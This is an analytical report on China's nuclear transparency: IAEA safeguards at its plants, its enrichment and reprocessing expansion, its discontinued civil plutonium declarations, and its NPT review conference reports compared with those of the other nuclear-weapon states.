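None of these criteria is meant to catch the host cheating. The two Chinese plants fit them well. One is a power reactor, probably the demonstration high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The IAEA selected that project and then worked out with China how to safeguard this new type of reactor, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The other is an enrichment plant, probably one that Russia supplied at Hanzhong, Shaanxi, since a supplier can insist on safeguards.

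China is also allowed to withdraw material from safeguards. In 2018 the IAEA reported no withdrawals from selected plants in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. It left China off that list, which implies that China withdrew some material. The amount and purpose are not public. The withdrawal may have been routine, for example if low-enriched uranium went from the inspected plant to a fuel factory that the IAEA had not selected.

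### China and the other four

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in each nuclear-weapon state. The figures for 2018 are available only because the agency's restricted report for that year appeared on a law blog. The last column of the table shows the plants under safeguards in 2024, from the yearly survey of nuclear policy by Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), a Japanese regional government.

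| State | Plants offered, 2018 | Selected | Inspections | Person-days of inspection | Inventory lists sent | Under safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | 61 | 4 | Power reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | 123 | 39 | Fuel factory, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | Store |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | 188 | 70 | Enrichment plant, two stores |
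| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 8 | Store |

China received more inspections than Russia or the United States and far fewer than France or the United Kingdom. The IAEA selected 12 percent of the plants China offered, a higher share than in any of the other states except France.

The seven inspections in China in 2018 covered two plants. Only one can have been at a research reactor, because the IAEA made just one such inspection across all five states that year. The other six were almost certainly at the enrichment plant. The IAEA did not inspect the third selected plant, the power reactor. Its inspectors did not visit a power reactor in any of the five states that year, except to check designs.

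Inventory lists indicate that countries differ in how much they report to the IAEA about plants it does not inspect, which the inspection counts do not show. Each list itemises the nuclear material in a plant or part of a plant. France and the United Kingdom sent many more lists than they had plants selected for inspection, so they evidently report on other plants too. China sent four lists for three selected plants, which suggests that it reports on little else. Russia's figures show the same pattern as China's.

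Later figures are less complete. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* reports 79 inspections for the five states together in 2019, up from 70. China's research reactor was still under safeguards that year, according to Hiroshima for Peace, but it had dropped off the list by 2022. China or the IAEA could have removed it, or the reactor might have closed. In 2024 France had 10 inspections, and ONR, the British nuclear regulator, counted 37 in the United Kingdom. There is no public figure for China, even in the foreign ministry's 2026 report.

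### Why the number is so low

The IAEA made 2,195 inspections worldwide in 2018, of which 385 were in Iran and 70 in the five nuclear-weapon states. An inspection in China could show only that material had left a selected plant in a way China's agreement with the IAEA does not allow, while one in Brazil could help reveal that the government was breaking its promise never to build a bomb. The IAEA noted that its budget had not kept pace with the number of plants and the amount of material it has to check.

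China is expensive to inspect, too. Including travel and rest, each visit to a Chinese plant in 2018 took about 15 days of inspectors' time, compared with about seven in the United Kingdom. (These averages include visits to check a plant's design.)

If China offered more plants for inspection, the IAEA would not necessarily carry out more inspections. It selected 3 of the 25 plants that China offered in 2018, and 1 of the 292 that the United States offered. It would be unfair to treat the low number of inspections as evidence that China was keeping inspectors out.

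But the IAEA can select only from what a state offers, and China's offer compares less well with those of France and the United Kingdom. France has placed its La Hague reprocessing plant, its Georges Besse enrichment plant and a plutonium fuel factory under IAEA safeguards. All French civil nuclear material is also subject to inspection by Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system. The United Kingdom told NPT members that all its enrichment and reprocessing since 1998 had taken place under safeguards. China has no regional inspectorate like Euratom, so a Chinese plant that the IAEA does not inspect has no international inspectors.

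### What China's Additional Protocol leaves out

China's Additional Protocol took effect on 28 March 2002. France and the United Kingdom followed in April 2004, Russia in 2007 and the United States in 2009, so China is right that it was first. But its protocol is one of the two weakest, because it does not give inspectors complementary access, the right to visit places beyond those they check under ordinary safeguards. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, Russia's protocol does not grant this access either, the French and British protocols grant it in limited form, and the American protocol grants it on terms similar to those for non-nuclear-weapon states.

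This made little practical difference in 2018, when inspectors used complementary access twice in France and never in the other four states. It would matter more if another government suspected that an undeclared Chinese site was being used for work China had promised to keep peaceful, because the IAEA would have no right under the protocol to inspect it.

China's protocol requires it to give the IAEA information, and in 2018 it sent 11 declarations, about as many as Russia (10) and the United Kingdom (12). These declarations are mainly useful for checking other countries. If China reported selling reactor equipment to a state that had declared no use for it, the IAEA would have a reason to question that state. The protocol therefore helps stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it reveals little about China's own programme.

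### The plants outside safeguards

By April 2026 China's list had grown from 25 plants to 30. The foreign ministry says they include research reactors, three types of power reactor (pressurised water, heavy water and high-temperature gas-cooled), one enrichment plant and a production line for nuclear fuel. It does not name the plants, and the word "include" means there may be other types.

Even so, most of China's power reactors must be outside the list. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, counted 64 in operation in September 2026 and 38 under construction. Zhang, of Harvard's Belfer Center, follows the Chinese nuclear industry through satellite images, Chinese publications and conversations with Chinese experts. At least four of the 30 listed plants are research reactors or fuel plants. If each of the others is a single power reactor, the list covers at most 26 of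 the 64. In 2024 the IAEA had only one Chinese power reactor under safeguards.

The ministry mentions no reprocessing plant or fast reactor, and the IAEA had neither type under safeguards in China in 2024. China now has both. Its first demonstration reprocessing plant, at Jinta in Gansu province, has apparently started operating, according to *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026). The first of two large fast reactors at Xiapu joined the grid in early 2024, and the second probably began trial operation in autumn 2026 (Zhang, 2026).

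The IAEA's conclusion about China and the other four nuclear-weapon states covers only material in the selected plants. For 70 other states in 2018, it could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA acknowledged that it does not have access to all nuclear facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The enrichment expansion

Enrichment plants are the most important gap in China's list. They raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few percent and weapons need about 90 percent, but centrifuges can produce both. A plant's annual capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU).

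In late 2024 the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation began building three large enrichment plants, one at each of its main sites. The table combines estimates from *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026) and from a second post Zhang published three days later.

| Site | Capacity before, million SWU a year | New plant apparently complete | Capacity with new plant |
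|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | 4.4 | February 2026 | 5.9 to 6.4 |
| Hanzhong | 2.6 | December 2025 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Emeishan | About 4 | April 2026 | 5.5 to 6.0 |

Zhang expected all three to start operating as early as late 2026. In October, Zhang estimated that China's total commercial capacity would reach about 15.4 million SWU a year by the end of 2026, roughly double the 7.4 million of 2020. China publishes no official figures, and Zhang's total is slightly below the sum of the September ranges, so the individual estimates are best treated as approximate.

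Most experts think the new plants are for civil reactors. Zhang's September post fits that view. It estimated that 14.4 million SWU a year, not counting the new Emeishan plant, would be enough for the 110 gigawatts of nuclear power China plans to have by 2030. Zhang's October paper argues that supporting China's nuclear weapons programme is also an important purpose of the current construction. The arsenal has grown quickly over the same period, to about 620 warheads in 2026, and the US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

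The timing gives this argument some support. By Zhang's rule of thumb, a gigawatt of ordinary reactors needs about 0.13 million SWU a year, so the reactors operating in September 2026 need about 8.3 million. China will soon have enough enrichment capacity to produce almost twice that. The three new buildings each took roughly a year and a half or less to build, so China could have waited longer before starting them. But new reactors need fuel before they start up, and China may want to stockpile fuel or sell it abroad. Reactor construction has also sped up since 2020, so the enrichment boom coincides with faster reactor building as well as the growth of the arsenal.

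Enriching enough uranium for 400 more warheads would take only about one year's output from one of the new plants. *Countries*, a set of profiles by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), estimates that China has about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 600 weapons, or about 23 kg per weapon. At that ratio, 400 more warheads would require about 9 tonnes. Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 200 separative work units (SWU), so 9 tonnes would take a little under 2 million SWU.

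The capacity figures give only limited support to either side. The expansion is far larger than weapons would require, so weapons cannot explain most of it. But China could also produce enough uranium for hundreds of warheads without leaving a noticeable gap in its civil supply.

Inspectors could settle part of the question if they had access. At the enrichment plant that the IAEA has selected, they can compare the uranium going in and out with China's accounts and measure its enrichment. They have the right to do this at the new plants only if China lists those plants and the IAEA selects them. Satellite images show buildings and cooling towers, from which Zhang can estimate capacity, but they do not show the enrichment level or where the uranium goes.

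Even if one of these plants were making uranium for weapons, China would not be violating the NPT. Inspectors would only learn that a plant generally considered civil also had a military use. China could reduce suspicion fairly easily by adding the three new plants to its list, although the IAEA would need the money and the will to select them for inspection. That would still leave out the older Heping plant in Sichuan, which once made highly enriched uranium for weapons and, according to IPFM, still operates. China probably stopped this production in 1987, but it has never officially said so.

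## The end of China's civil plutonium reports

In 1997 China promised to publish its stock of civil plutonium every year, though it has never promised to publish figures on uranium enrichment. It kept its promise on plutonium fairly well for two decades, but its last report, which gave a stock of 40.9 kg, was for the end of 2016. The reports stopped at about the time when China's pilot reprocessing plant may have started producing that much plutonium every month. An oversight is therefore unlikely, but the evidence does not show whether China wants the plutonium for weapons or simply prefers that others not know how much it has.

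### What China reported until 2017

The guidelines ask for yearly figures for the plutonium stock and the plutonium in spent fuel, and for an occasional statement of nuclear strategy, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. In its 1997 note to the IAEA, China limited its promise to two numbered paragraphs, which appear to cover the strategy and the stock but not the spent fuel. China therefore did not break its promise by leaving a spent-fuel estimate out of its reports.

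China sent its first report in February 1998. It declared a civil plutonium stock of zero and said that it was building a pilot reprocessing plant, wanted to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, and planned a small experimental fast reactor (IAEA, *Comunicaciones recibidas de determinados Estados Miembros en relación con sus políticas*, 1998, Spanish edition). China had thus outlined its plutonium programme long before outsiders began to worry about it.

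China first reported a civil plutonium stock above zero for the end of 2010, when it held 13.8 kg. The reporting form calls for rounding to the nearest 100 kg and lets a state describe any amount below 50 kg as just that, as Belgium does. China gave its stock to the nearest 100 grams, disclosing more than the form required. Its final note, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), is dated 18 September 2017 and refers to "China's commitment under the Guidelines", so China evidently still considered itself bound by its promise at that point.

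Most of the nine states send their figures by the end of the following year, so the table uses that as a reasonable cutoff for timeliness, based on the dates in the IAEA's catalogue. The table leaves out France, Germany and the United Kingdom because the catalogue does not date most of their notes.

| State | Figures for 2002 to 2016 sent by the end of the following year | Reports filed for 2017 to 2024 |
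|---|---|---|
| China | 14 of 15 | 0 of 8 |
| Russia | 14 of 15 | 8 of 8 |
| United States | 11 of 15 | 6 of 8 |
| Belgium | 11 of 15 | 8 of 8 |
| Japan | 15 of 15 | 8 of 8 |
| Switzerland | 15 of 15 | 8 of 8 |

China was less regular before 2002. For example, its figure for the end of 1999 arrived no earlier than September 2001. After that, its only late figure was the one for 2008, which it sent with the 2009 figure in December 2010. Until 2017, China was more punctual than the United States.

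### Eight missing reports

China had filed no civil plutonium reports for 2017 to 2024 by 2 March 2026, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*. There is no sign of a later filing. In May 2026, Zhang still described the reports as discontinued and urged China to resume them. Based on when it filed earlier reports, China should also have reported its stock for the end of 2025 by about September 2026.

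The other eight states have all kept reporting, although the United States missed two years. The IAEA's catalogue has no American report for 2019, and there was none for 2023. The form also asks for the previous year's figures, so a state that skips one report can supply most of the missing figures in the next. The American report for 2024, for example, contains some data for 2023.

A report can also seem to be missing because the IAEA has not yet published it. In March 2025, IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* listed the British report as not submitted. The United Kingdom had sent it in September 2024, and the IAEA put it online in June 2025. A nine-month delay could not explain eight missing reports in a row. In 2021, when only three or four of China's reports were missing, Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University who studies nuclear materials, called the country's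 silence "unique at this point" in Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*.

Other nuclear-weapon states disclose far larger civil stocks. At the end of 2024 the United Kingdom held 140.9 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, France 113.7, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4. The United Kingdom publishes its civil stock every year even though it has only about 3.2 tonnes of military plutonium, close to the 2.9 tonnes estimated for China. This weakens the argument that a small nuclear power needs more secrecy.

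### The plants China has built

China has built most of the industry it described in 1998. A fuel plant can mix uranium with plutonium from reprocessing to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for fast reactors. These reactors can burn plutonium, but they can also produce plutonium very rich in plutonium-239, the isotope best suited to weapons.

| Plant | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot reprocessing plant, Jiuquan | 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year | Operating since 2010, perhaps at full capacity since 2017 |
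| Reprocessing Project I, Jinta | 200 tonnes a year | Apparently operating since mid-2025 or earlier |
| Project II, Jinta | 200 tonnes a year | Complete, according to Zhang |
| Project III, Jinta | Probably 200 tonnes a year | Under construction since 2023 |
| MOX fuel plant, Jinta | 20 tonnes of fuel a year | Complete by November 2024; may not be operating |
| First CFR-600 fast reactor, Xiapu | – | Trial operation from mid-2023; on the grid since early 2024 |
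| Second CFR-600, Xiapu | – | Probably in trial operation since autumn 2026 |

China has not officially announced that Project I or the second fast reactor is operating. Chinese accounts and satellite images of plumes above the plant that supplies Project I's steam led Zhang to infer that Project I is running. Zhang also says that images from November 2024 show that Project II is finished. But Yuki Kobayashi, a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, saw some buildings without roofs in an image from the same month and expected the plant to start in 2030 or later (*Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings*, 2025).

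The evidence that the second fast reactor is operating comes mainly from Chinese sources, according to *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026). Thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with it operating, but both reactors discharge cooling water through the same outlet, so warm water does not show which one is running.

For now China seems to have little civil use for the plutonium it separates. At full capacity Project I would produce about 2 tonnes a year. In May, Zhang calculated that the second fast reactor would need about 1 tonne a year if it ran on Chinese MOX fuel. By November an industry source had told Zhang that the reactor was using Russian uranium fuel, as the first one does. If so, most of China's new plutonium is probably going into storage, and the unreported stock is probably growing. This is not sinister in itself, since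 the United Kingdom and France have both accumulated around 100 tonnes of their own.

### What the missing figures could hide

The pilot plant can reprocess 50 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and each tonne contains about 10 kg of plutonium, so it can separate about 500 kg of plutonium a year. According to a conference report that Zhang cites, the plant reached full capacity in 2017. If it stayed at full capacity and China used none of the plutonium, the stockpile grew by about 4 tonnes over the eight years that the missing reports should have covered.

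Kobayashi assumes that a warhead needs 3 to 4 kg of plutonium. At 3.5 kg each, 4 tonnes would be enough for roughly 1,150 warheads, almost twice China's present arsenal. That estimate depends heavily on how well the plant has worked. From the end of 2010 to the end of 2016, the declared stock grew by only 27 kg, or 4.5 kg a year, less than 1 percent of the plant's nominal capacity. Kobayashi writes that the plant had a series of defects and probably did not operate fully until about 2019.

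| Assumption about the pilot plant | Civil stock at the end of 2024 | Equivalent in warheads at 3.5 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity from the start of 2017 | 4.0 tonnes | About 1,150 |
| Full capacity from the start of 2019 | 3.0 tonnes | About 870 |
| As slow as from 2011 to 2016 | 0.08 tonnes | About 20 |

The lowest estimate is unlikely, because China would probably not have built three plants four times as large if the pilot plant still barely worked. But when the reports stopped, outsiders lost the one-line entry that would have shown whether the stock was closer to 80 kg or 4 tonnes.

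All three warhead numbers are also too high in one respect, because the 3.5 kg figure is for weapon-grade plutonium. The pilot plant's plutonium probably comes mostly from ordinary power reactors, so it contains less plutonium-239 and is less suitable for weapons. The numbers are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

#### Does China need more plutonium for weapons?

Kobayashi points out that China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2022 to 500 in 2024, while IPFM's estimate of its military plutonium stayed at 2.9 tonnes. The new warheads should have used about 525 kg of plutonium. Kobayashi suggests that the data may lag behind events, that the difference may be within the margin of error, or that China may have added civil plutonium to its military stock.

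None of these explanations seems necessary. IPFM estimates that China produced 3.2 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and subtracts about 360 kg used in nuclear tests or lost in production. It does not subtract the plutonium in warheads, so the remaining 2.9 tonnes must include it, and building more warheads would not reduce the total.

The growth of China's arsenal is a better reason to think it might want more plutonium. At 3.5 kg each, its roughly 620 warheads contain about 2.2 tonnes. The 1,000 that the US Defense Department expects by 2030 would need 3.5 tonnes, 0.6 tonnes more than IPFM's central estimate of the whole military stock. If the true stock is at the top of IPFM's range and each warhead needs only 3 kg, China would have half a tonne to spare. If the stock is at the bottom and each warhead needs 4 kg, it would be 1.7 tonnes short. China could also use less plutonium in each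 warhead and a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Zhang notes that it may need new uranium for its warheads in any case.

China may therefore have a military use for more plutonium, but the amount is modest compared with what its civil plants can produce. A widely reported 2021 forecast of 1,270 weapons by 2030 was probably for China's whole arsenal, and the fast reactors would account for only about 440 of them. Al Jazeera reported the 1,270 as the number that the plutonium programme could supply, citing a study by von Hippel and others. The study's preface, reprinted in Ford (2021), *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, gives the expected production of weapon-grade plutonium as 1,440 kg from the two large fast reactors and 110 kg from the experimental one. Adding these to the existing 2.9 tonnes and dividing by 3.5 kg per weapon gives almost exactly 1,270.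 The two large reactors are also about a year behind the schedule that Al Jazeera reported.

### The conditions on Russian fuel

The fast reactors are the most worrying part of the programme because they can make high-quality plutonium, but China has also made its clearest promises about them. Russia agreed in 2018 to supply fuel for the CFR-600 throughout its life, and a 2019 contract covers the first seven years. IPFM believes China cannot use material from these reactors for military purposes because they rely on Russian fuel and technology. Kobayashi adds that China told the IAEA in 1988 that it would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. That promise would also cover two Canadian heavy-water reactors at Qinshan, which Kobayashi estimates could produce about 350 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

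This is a serious objection to the idea that China built the fast reactors to supply weapons. Breaking the promise would damage China's relations with a major nuclear supplier, and China could expect to be caught if Russia kept track of the spent fuel. But nobody outside the two governments can check whether Russia does, and the IAEA had no Chinese fast reactor under safeguards in 2024. China has also prepared to make its own fuel, at the MOX plant and at a uranium fuel line in Baotou. If it switched to that fuel, the condition attached to Russian fuel would not cover it, although the condition attached to Russian technology might.

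The Russian terms have little bearing on the missing reports. When China stopped filing, the first CFR-600 was at least four years from operating, so the missing figures for those years concern the pilot plant.

### Why China might have stopped

China has not publicly explained why it stopped reporting. In 2021 Al Jazeera asked the China Atomic Energy Authority, which is responsible for the reports, as well as the foreign ministry, the energy administration and the industry ministry. None of them answered.

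The source that comes closest to a Chinese position is a speech on reporting under the NPT, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025). In it, China argued that transparency and reporting "cannot replace nuclear disarmament" and that the countries with the largest arsenals should act first. That could justify saying little about warheads, but it does not explain why China published its civil plutonium stock for about twenty years and then stopped. The American and Russian arsenals were also much larger than China's when it was publishing those figures.

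#### Neglect or commercial reasons

China probably chose not to file the later plutonium reports. Neglect could explain one or two missing reports, and China had skipped a year before, in 2009, and then caught up. But the same government files its chemical declarations on time every year, and IPFM has pointed out the missing plutonium reports since at least 2019.

China may have stopped reporting for commercial reasons, but this explanation is not very convincing. Yearly stock figures reveal how well a reprocessing plant works, and China published them during the years when its pilot plant worked badly. It would be odd to start hiding them once the plant had improved.

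#### Worsening relations

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told Al Jazeera that the United States destroyed China's interest in arms control talks by leaving a treaty on missile defence in 2002. Von Hippel mentioned the growing hostility between the two countries under President Trump.

The dates do not fit the 2002 explanation, because China's reports became more regular after that year. Hostility under Trump fits better, since China sent its last report eight months after he took office. But poor relations do not explain why China stopped its plutonium reports and kept sending its yearly reports under the biological weapons treaty, which are also only politically binding. Poor relations probably made it easier to stop but were not the main reason.

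#### Military use

The case for a military motive rests mostly on timing. China stopped reporting at about the time the pilot plant may have reached full capacity, and its arsenal began to grow quickly soon afterwards. China has also refused to declare a moratorium on producing plutonium and uranium for weapons. Christopher Ford and Thomas Countryman, who were responsible for US non-proliferation policy under Trump and Obama respectively, add that China worked with Pakistan for years to block negotiations on a treaty to ban such production.

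Even so, Ford and Countryman wrote in 2021 that there was no evidence that China intended to divert its civil plutonium to weapons. They worried that it could do so later. Nobody inspects the figures in these reports, so a government that was secretly moving plutonium into weapons could have kept filing plausible numbers, which would have attracted less attention than stopping did. This argument is not decisive, because a false figure might eventually have been exposed and done more damage than silence.

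#### Ambiguity

China may want to keep the option of using civil plutonium in weapons, without having decided to do so, and may see an advantage in other countries not knowing whether it could. This explains the timing as well as the military explanation does. Rivals could infer almost nothing about how large China's arsenal could become from a stock of 41 kg, but they could infer a great deal from several tonnes.

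Publishing the figure would also be awkward because China often describes Japan's plutonium as a security threat, a charge Ford and Countryman call hypocritical. Japan owned 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, but only 8.6 tonnes of it were in Japan. China may already have half as much as is in Japan. If the pilot plant and Project I both ran at full capacity and China used none of the plutonium, its stock would pass 8.6 tonnes in about 2028. Japan has no nuclear weapons, accepts IAEA safeguards on all its plutonium and has published its stock every year.

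The evidence counts fairly strongly against neglect and commercial reasons as the main explanation for such a long silence. It cannot separate military use from ambiguity, because either would lead China to stop reporting when the stock became large enough to matter. It also cannot show how much the embarrassment over Japan contributed.

A new report would help, but perhaps less than hoped. If China declared about 4 tonnes in storage, large-scale diversion from the pilot plant would look unlikely, although nobody could check the figure. If it declared 500 kg, outsiders would not know whether the plant had worked badly or most of the plutonium had gone elsewhere. They would need the plant's operating records, or inspectors at the storage site, to find out.

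## China's reports to NPT conferences compared with those of other nuclear-weapon states

China reported to the last two NPT review conferences, in 2022 and 2026, and followed the agreed headings both times. Neither report gives a number of warheads. The rules allow this, because the headings list topics and don't require figures. But in 2022 the other four nuclear-weapon states all gave some indication of the size of their arsenals under the same headings, so weak rules only partly explain China's omission. Some of those states have since become less open.

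### How the five states came to share headings

In 1995 NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. Many non-nuclear-weapon states feared they would lose their leverage over disarmament if the treaty was extended indefinitely. In return for agreeing, they wanted better ways to hold the nuclear-weapon states to account, and the 2000 conference called for regular reports.

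The first reports varied so much that other members began proposing standard contents, according to *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell, 2026), a paper for the British think tank BASIC. In 2008 Japan suggested that the nuclear-weapon states report their warheads, delivery systems, dismantling, production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs) and changes in doctrine. Australia and New Zealand made a similar proposal in 2010. The 2010 conference did not go that far, but it asked the five to report on disarmament by 2014 and encouraged them to agree on a standard form.

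The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that includes Japan, Germany and Australia, then drafted a form asking for these details. The five nuclear-weapon states, led by France, wrote their own form instead and agreed on it in 2013. Its main sections cover disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The disarmament section has headings for doctrine, for weapons and arms control, for transparency and for other issues. A government can answer the heading on weapons with a warhead count or with a paragraph of principles. Hartwell thinks this flexibility is why the arrangement has lasted.

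China led a parallel project to agree on definitions, which produced a glossary of 227 nuclear terms in 2015. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore shared a vocabulary and a structure for their reports, but still did not report a common set of figures.

### The five reports of 2022

The table condenses Hartwell's comparison of the disarmament sections.

| Topic | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
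|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead numbers | Total stockpile | Upper limit | Upper limit | No total; cites treaty limits | None |
| New weapons and delivery systems | Brief descriptions; no dates or costs | Reasons and some details | Brief mention | Mostly non-nuclear forces | Mentioned; no details |
| Fissile material | Quantities held and declared surplus | Production moratorium; no quantities | Moratorium; closed plants | Moratorium; past disposal | Past cutbacks; no quantities |
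| Doctrine | Detailed, including alert practices | Minimum deterrence and NATO | Defensive deterrence, with a single nuclear warning | Detailed conditions for use | No first use; minimum deterrence |
| Dismantling | Cumulative totals | Past cuts; no figures | Past cuts; few figures | Indirectly, through old treaties | Not addressed |

Of the five nuclear-weapon states, China disclosed the least about warheads and dismantling, and it was the only one without a moratorium on producing fissile material to report. It disclosed less about dismantling partly because the United States and Russia made the large cuts after the Cold War. China was about as open about its nuclear doctrine as the others.

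All five governments reported under the same headings for the same conference, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The verification researchers would expect such loose rules to produce thin reports, and several were thin. But the rules do not explain why China disclosed less than Britain or France, which have smaller arsenals.

### Who filed when for 2026

| State | Draft or early version | Report for the 2026 conference |
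|---|---|---|
| France | – | Spring 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 11 March 2025 | 26 February 2026 |
| Russia | 2 March 2026 | Before the conference |
| China | – | 21 April 2026 |
| United States | – | By 30 April 2026 |

Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists reports from only two nuclear-weapon states, France and Britain. Britain's was a draft, and the UK Government published the final version the following February as *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026). The date for Russia's advance report comes from the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

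The American report was the last to appear. On 1 May, four days after the conference opened, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, told delegates that the United States had "recently released" it and had held a discussion of it the day before (Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*). The United States had also filed a report at the 2023 preparatory meeting.

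No rule sets a deadline for NPT reports. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative has proposed four weeks before the conference, which would have been 30 March, and China and the United States would both have missed that date. Lateness matters more than it does for chemical declarations because no inspector will check an NPT report. Its main use is to let other governments ask questions, and China gave them six days to read its report before the conference opened.

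### China's report of April 2026

The report that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published has 97 numbered paragraphs, and 35 of them cover disarmament. It covers doctrine in the most detail. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances, and never to use them against a state that has none. It says it has never deployed them abroad. Its forces stay at "a moderate level of alert" in normal times, and only the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can order a higher level.

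On delivery systems, China names five missiles that it displayed at a parade in September 2025, when it first showed its land, sea and air nuclear forces together. It doesn't say how many of each it has. It also says it warned the United States, Russia and other countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A 2009 agreement with Russia, which the two governments extended by ten years in 2020, requires each to notify the other of missile launches.

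The report gives no figure for China's military or civil fissile material and announces no moratorium on producing it for weapons. China supports negotiating a treaty to ban such production. As evidence of restraint, China points to nuclear weapons facilities it has closed in Chongqing and Qinghai. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the disused 816 facility in Chongqing, where construction stopped at 85 percent completion. The visit disclosed information about China's past program, but visitors could learn nothing there about current production.

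The report does not mention dismantling any warheads and gives no stockpile total, range or upper limit. It does give precise figures on other subjects, including China's share of an IAEA aid fund (14.675 percent), its nuclear power capacity (62.48 million kilowatts) and the length of a fusion experiment (1,066 seconds).

### Estimates of the arsenal

Outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 350 warheads in 2022 and about 620 in 2026. If both are roughly right, it grew by more than three-quarters between the two conferences. No one could have learned this from China's reports alone. China writes that it keeps its force at "the minimum level required for national security", which could describe 350 warheads or 1,000, because China decides what its security requires.

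China's nuclear force is much smaller than that of the United States in warheads, but the gap in launchers is narrower. The United States had 3,750 warheads in its stockpile in September 2020, about six times China's present estimated total. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* lists an estimated 550 strategic launchers for China, including missile silos that are still empty. It lists fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, and about 96 for France and Britain together. China's actual strength depends heavily on how many silos are empty, which is one of the hardest things for outsiders to see.

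### China's case for secrecy

China describes its policy as "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". It argues that the five nuclear-weapon states differ in the size of their forces, their strategies and the threats they face, so each should decide for itself what to disclose. It calls its no-first-use policy "the most practical measure of transparency". The *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) repeats that openness must be voluntary and that no single template fits every state.

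China's secrecy about its arsenal has a respectable military rationale. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, explain that a nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive one. If a country has 100 missiles and 300 silos, an attacker who does not know which silos are full has 300 targets instead of 100. Hartwell and Spilman add that ambiguity can be especially useful to the weaker side. There is also some historical precedent for China's position. The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed very little to each other for two decades, and began negotiating exchanges of information only when their arsenals were nearly equal.

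But the example mostly justifies hiding where the missiles are, because an attacker could not tell from a national total which silos to hit. A total could still help an attacker with good missile defences judge how many interceptors it would need to stop the missiles that survived. This is probably the best argument for hiding the total as well. China does not make it explicitly, although in its report it objects strongly to Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that the United States began in 2025.

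Britain and France have published ceilings on their arsenals despite having fewer weapons than China, apparently without thinking that this endangered them. But they are American allies, so they do not have to plan for an American attack, and they rely heavily on submarines, which are hard to find whatever total a government publishes. Their example shows that a small nuclear power can publish a ceiling, but not that China could do so at equally low risk.

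Secrecy also has drawbacks for China. Hartwell and Spilman note that rivals who lack information tend to plan for the worst case. If American planners overestimate China's future arsenal, they may buy more weapons and missile defences, which would leave China less secure. A published ceiling on the arsenal could reduce that risk if others believed it, though nobody could verify it.

China's claim about no-first-use is partly right. A warhead count reveals little about when a government would use its weapons, and Hartwell and Spilman argue that numbers build confidence mainly when governments can also question each other about their intentions. But a no-first-use promise is still a poor substitute for a warhead count, because other governments cannot check the promise until a crisis, when it might be too late.

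China has discussed its doctrine privately with the other four nuclear-weapon states, including at a meeting of experts in Dubai in December 2024. But *Transparency and Accountability*, a briefing by Mukhatzhanova from a research centre in Vienna, reports that China has resisted formal discussions of national reports with the wider membership. In 2023 China, Russia and Iran rejected draft recommendations that included such discussions. This resistance is surprising if doctrine is what matters, and the survivability argument does not explain it well, because China could answer questions about a published doctrine without revealing the location or number of any missile.

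#### The dispute over who should report

China and Russia also want to require non-nuclear-weapon states in what they call "nuclear alliances", such as NATO, to report on the role of nuclear weapons in their own security policies. American allies reply that this would create a third class of NPT member that the treaty does not recognise. According to Mukhatzhanova, the disagreement between China and these allies was the main reason members failed to adopt a decision on better reporting in 2025.

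China's demand, which the Non-Aligned states have generally supported, is consistent with its view that rules should apply to everyone. It would also suit a government that wanted no new rules. The record does not show which motive mattered more.

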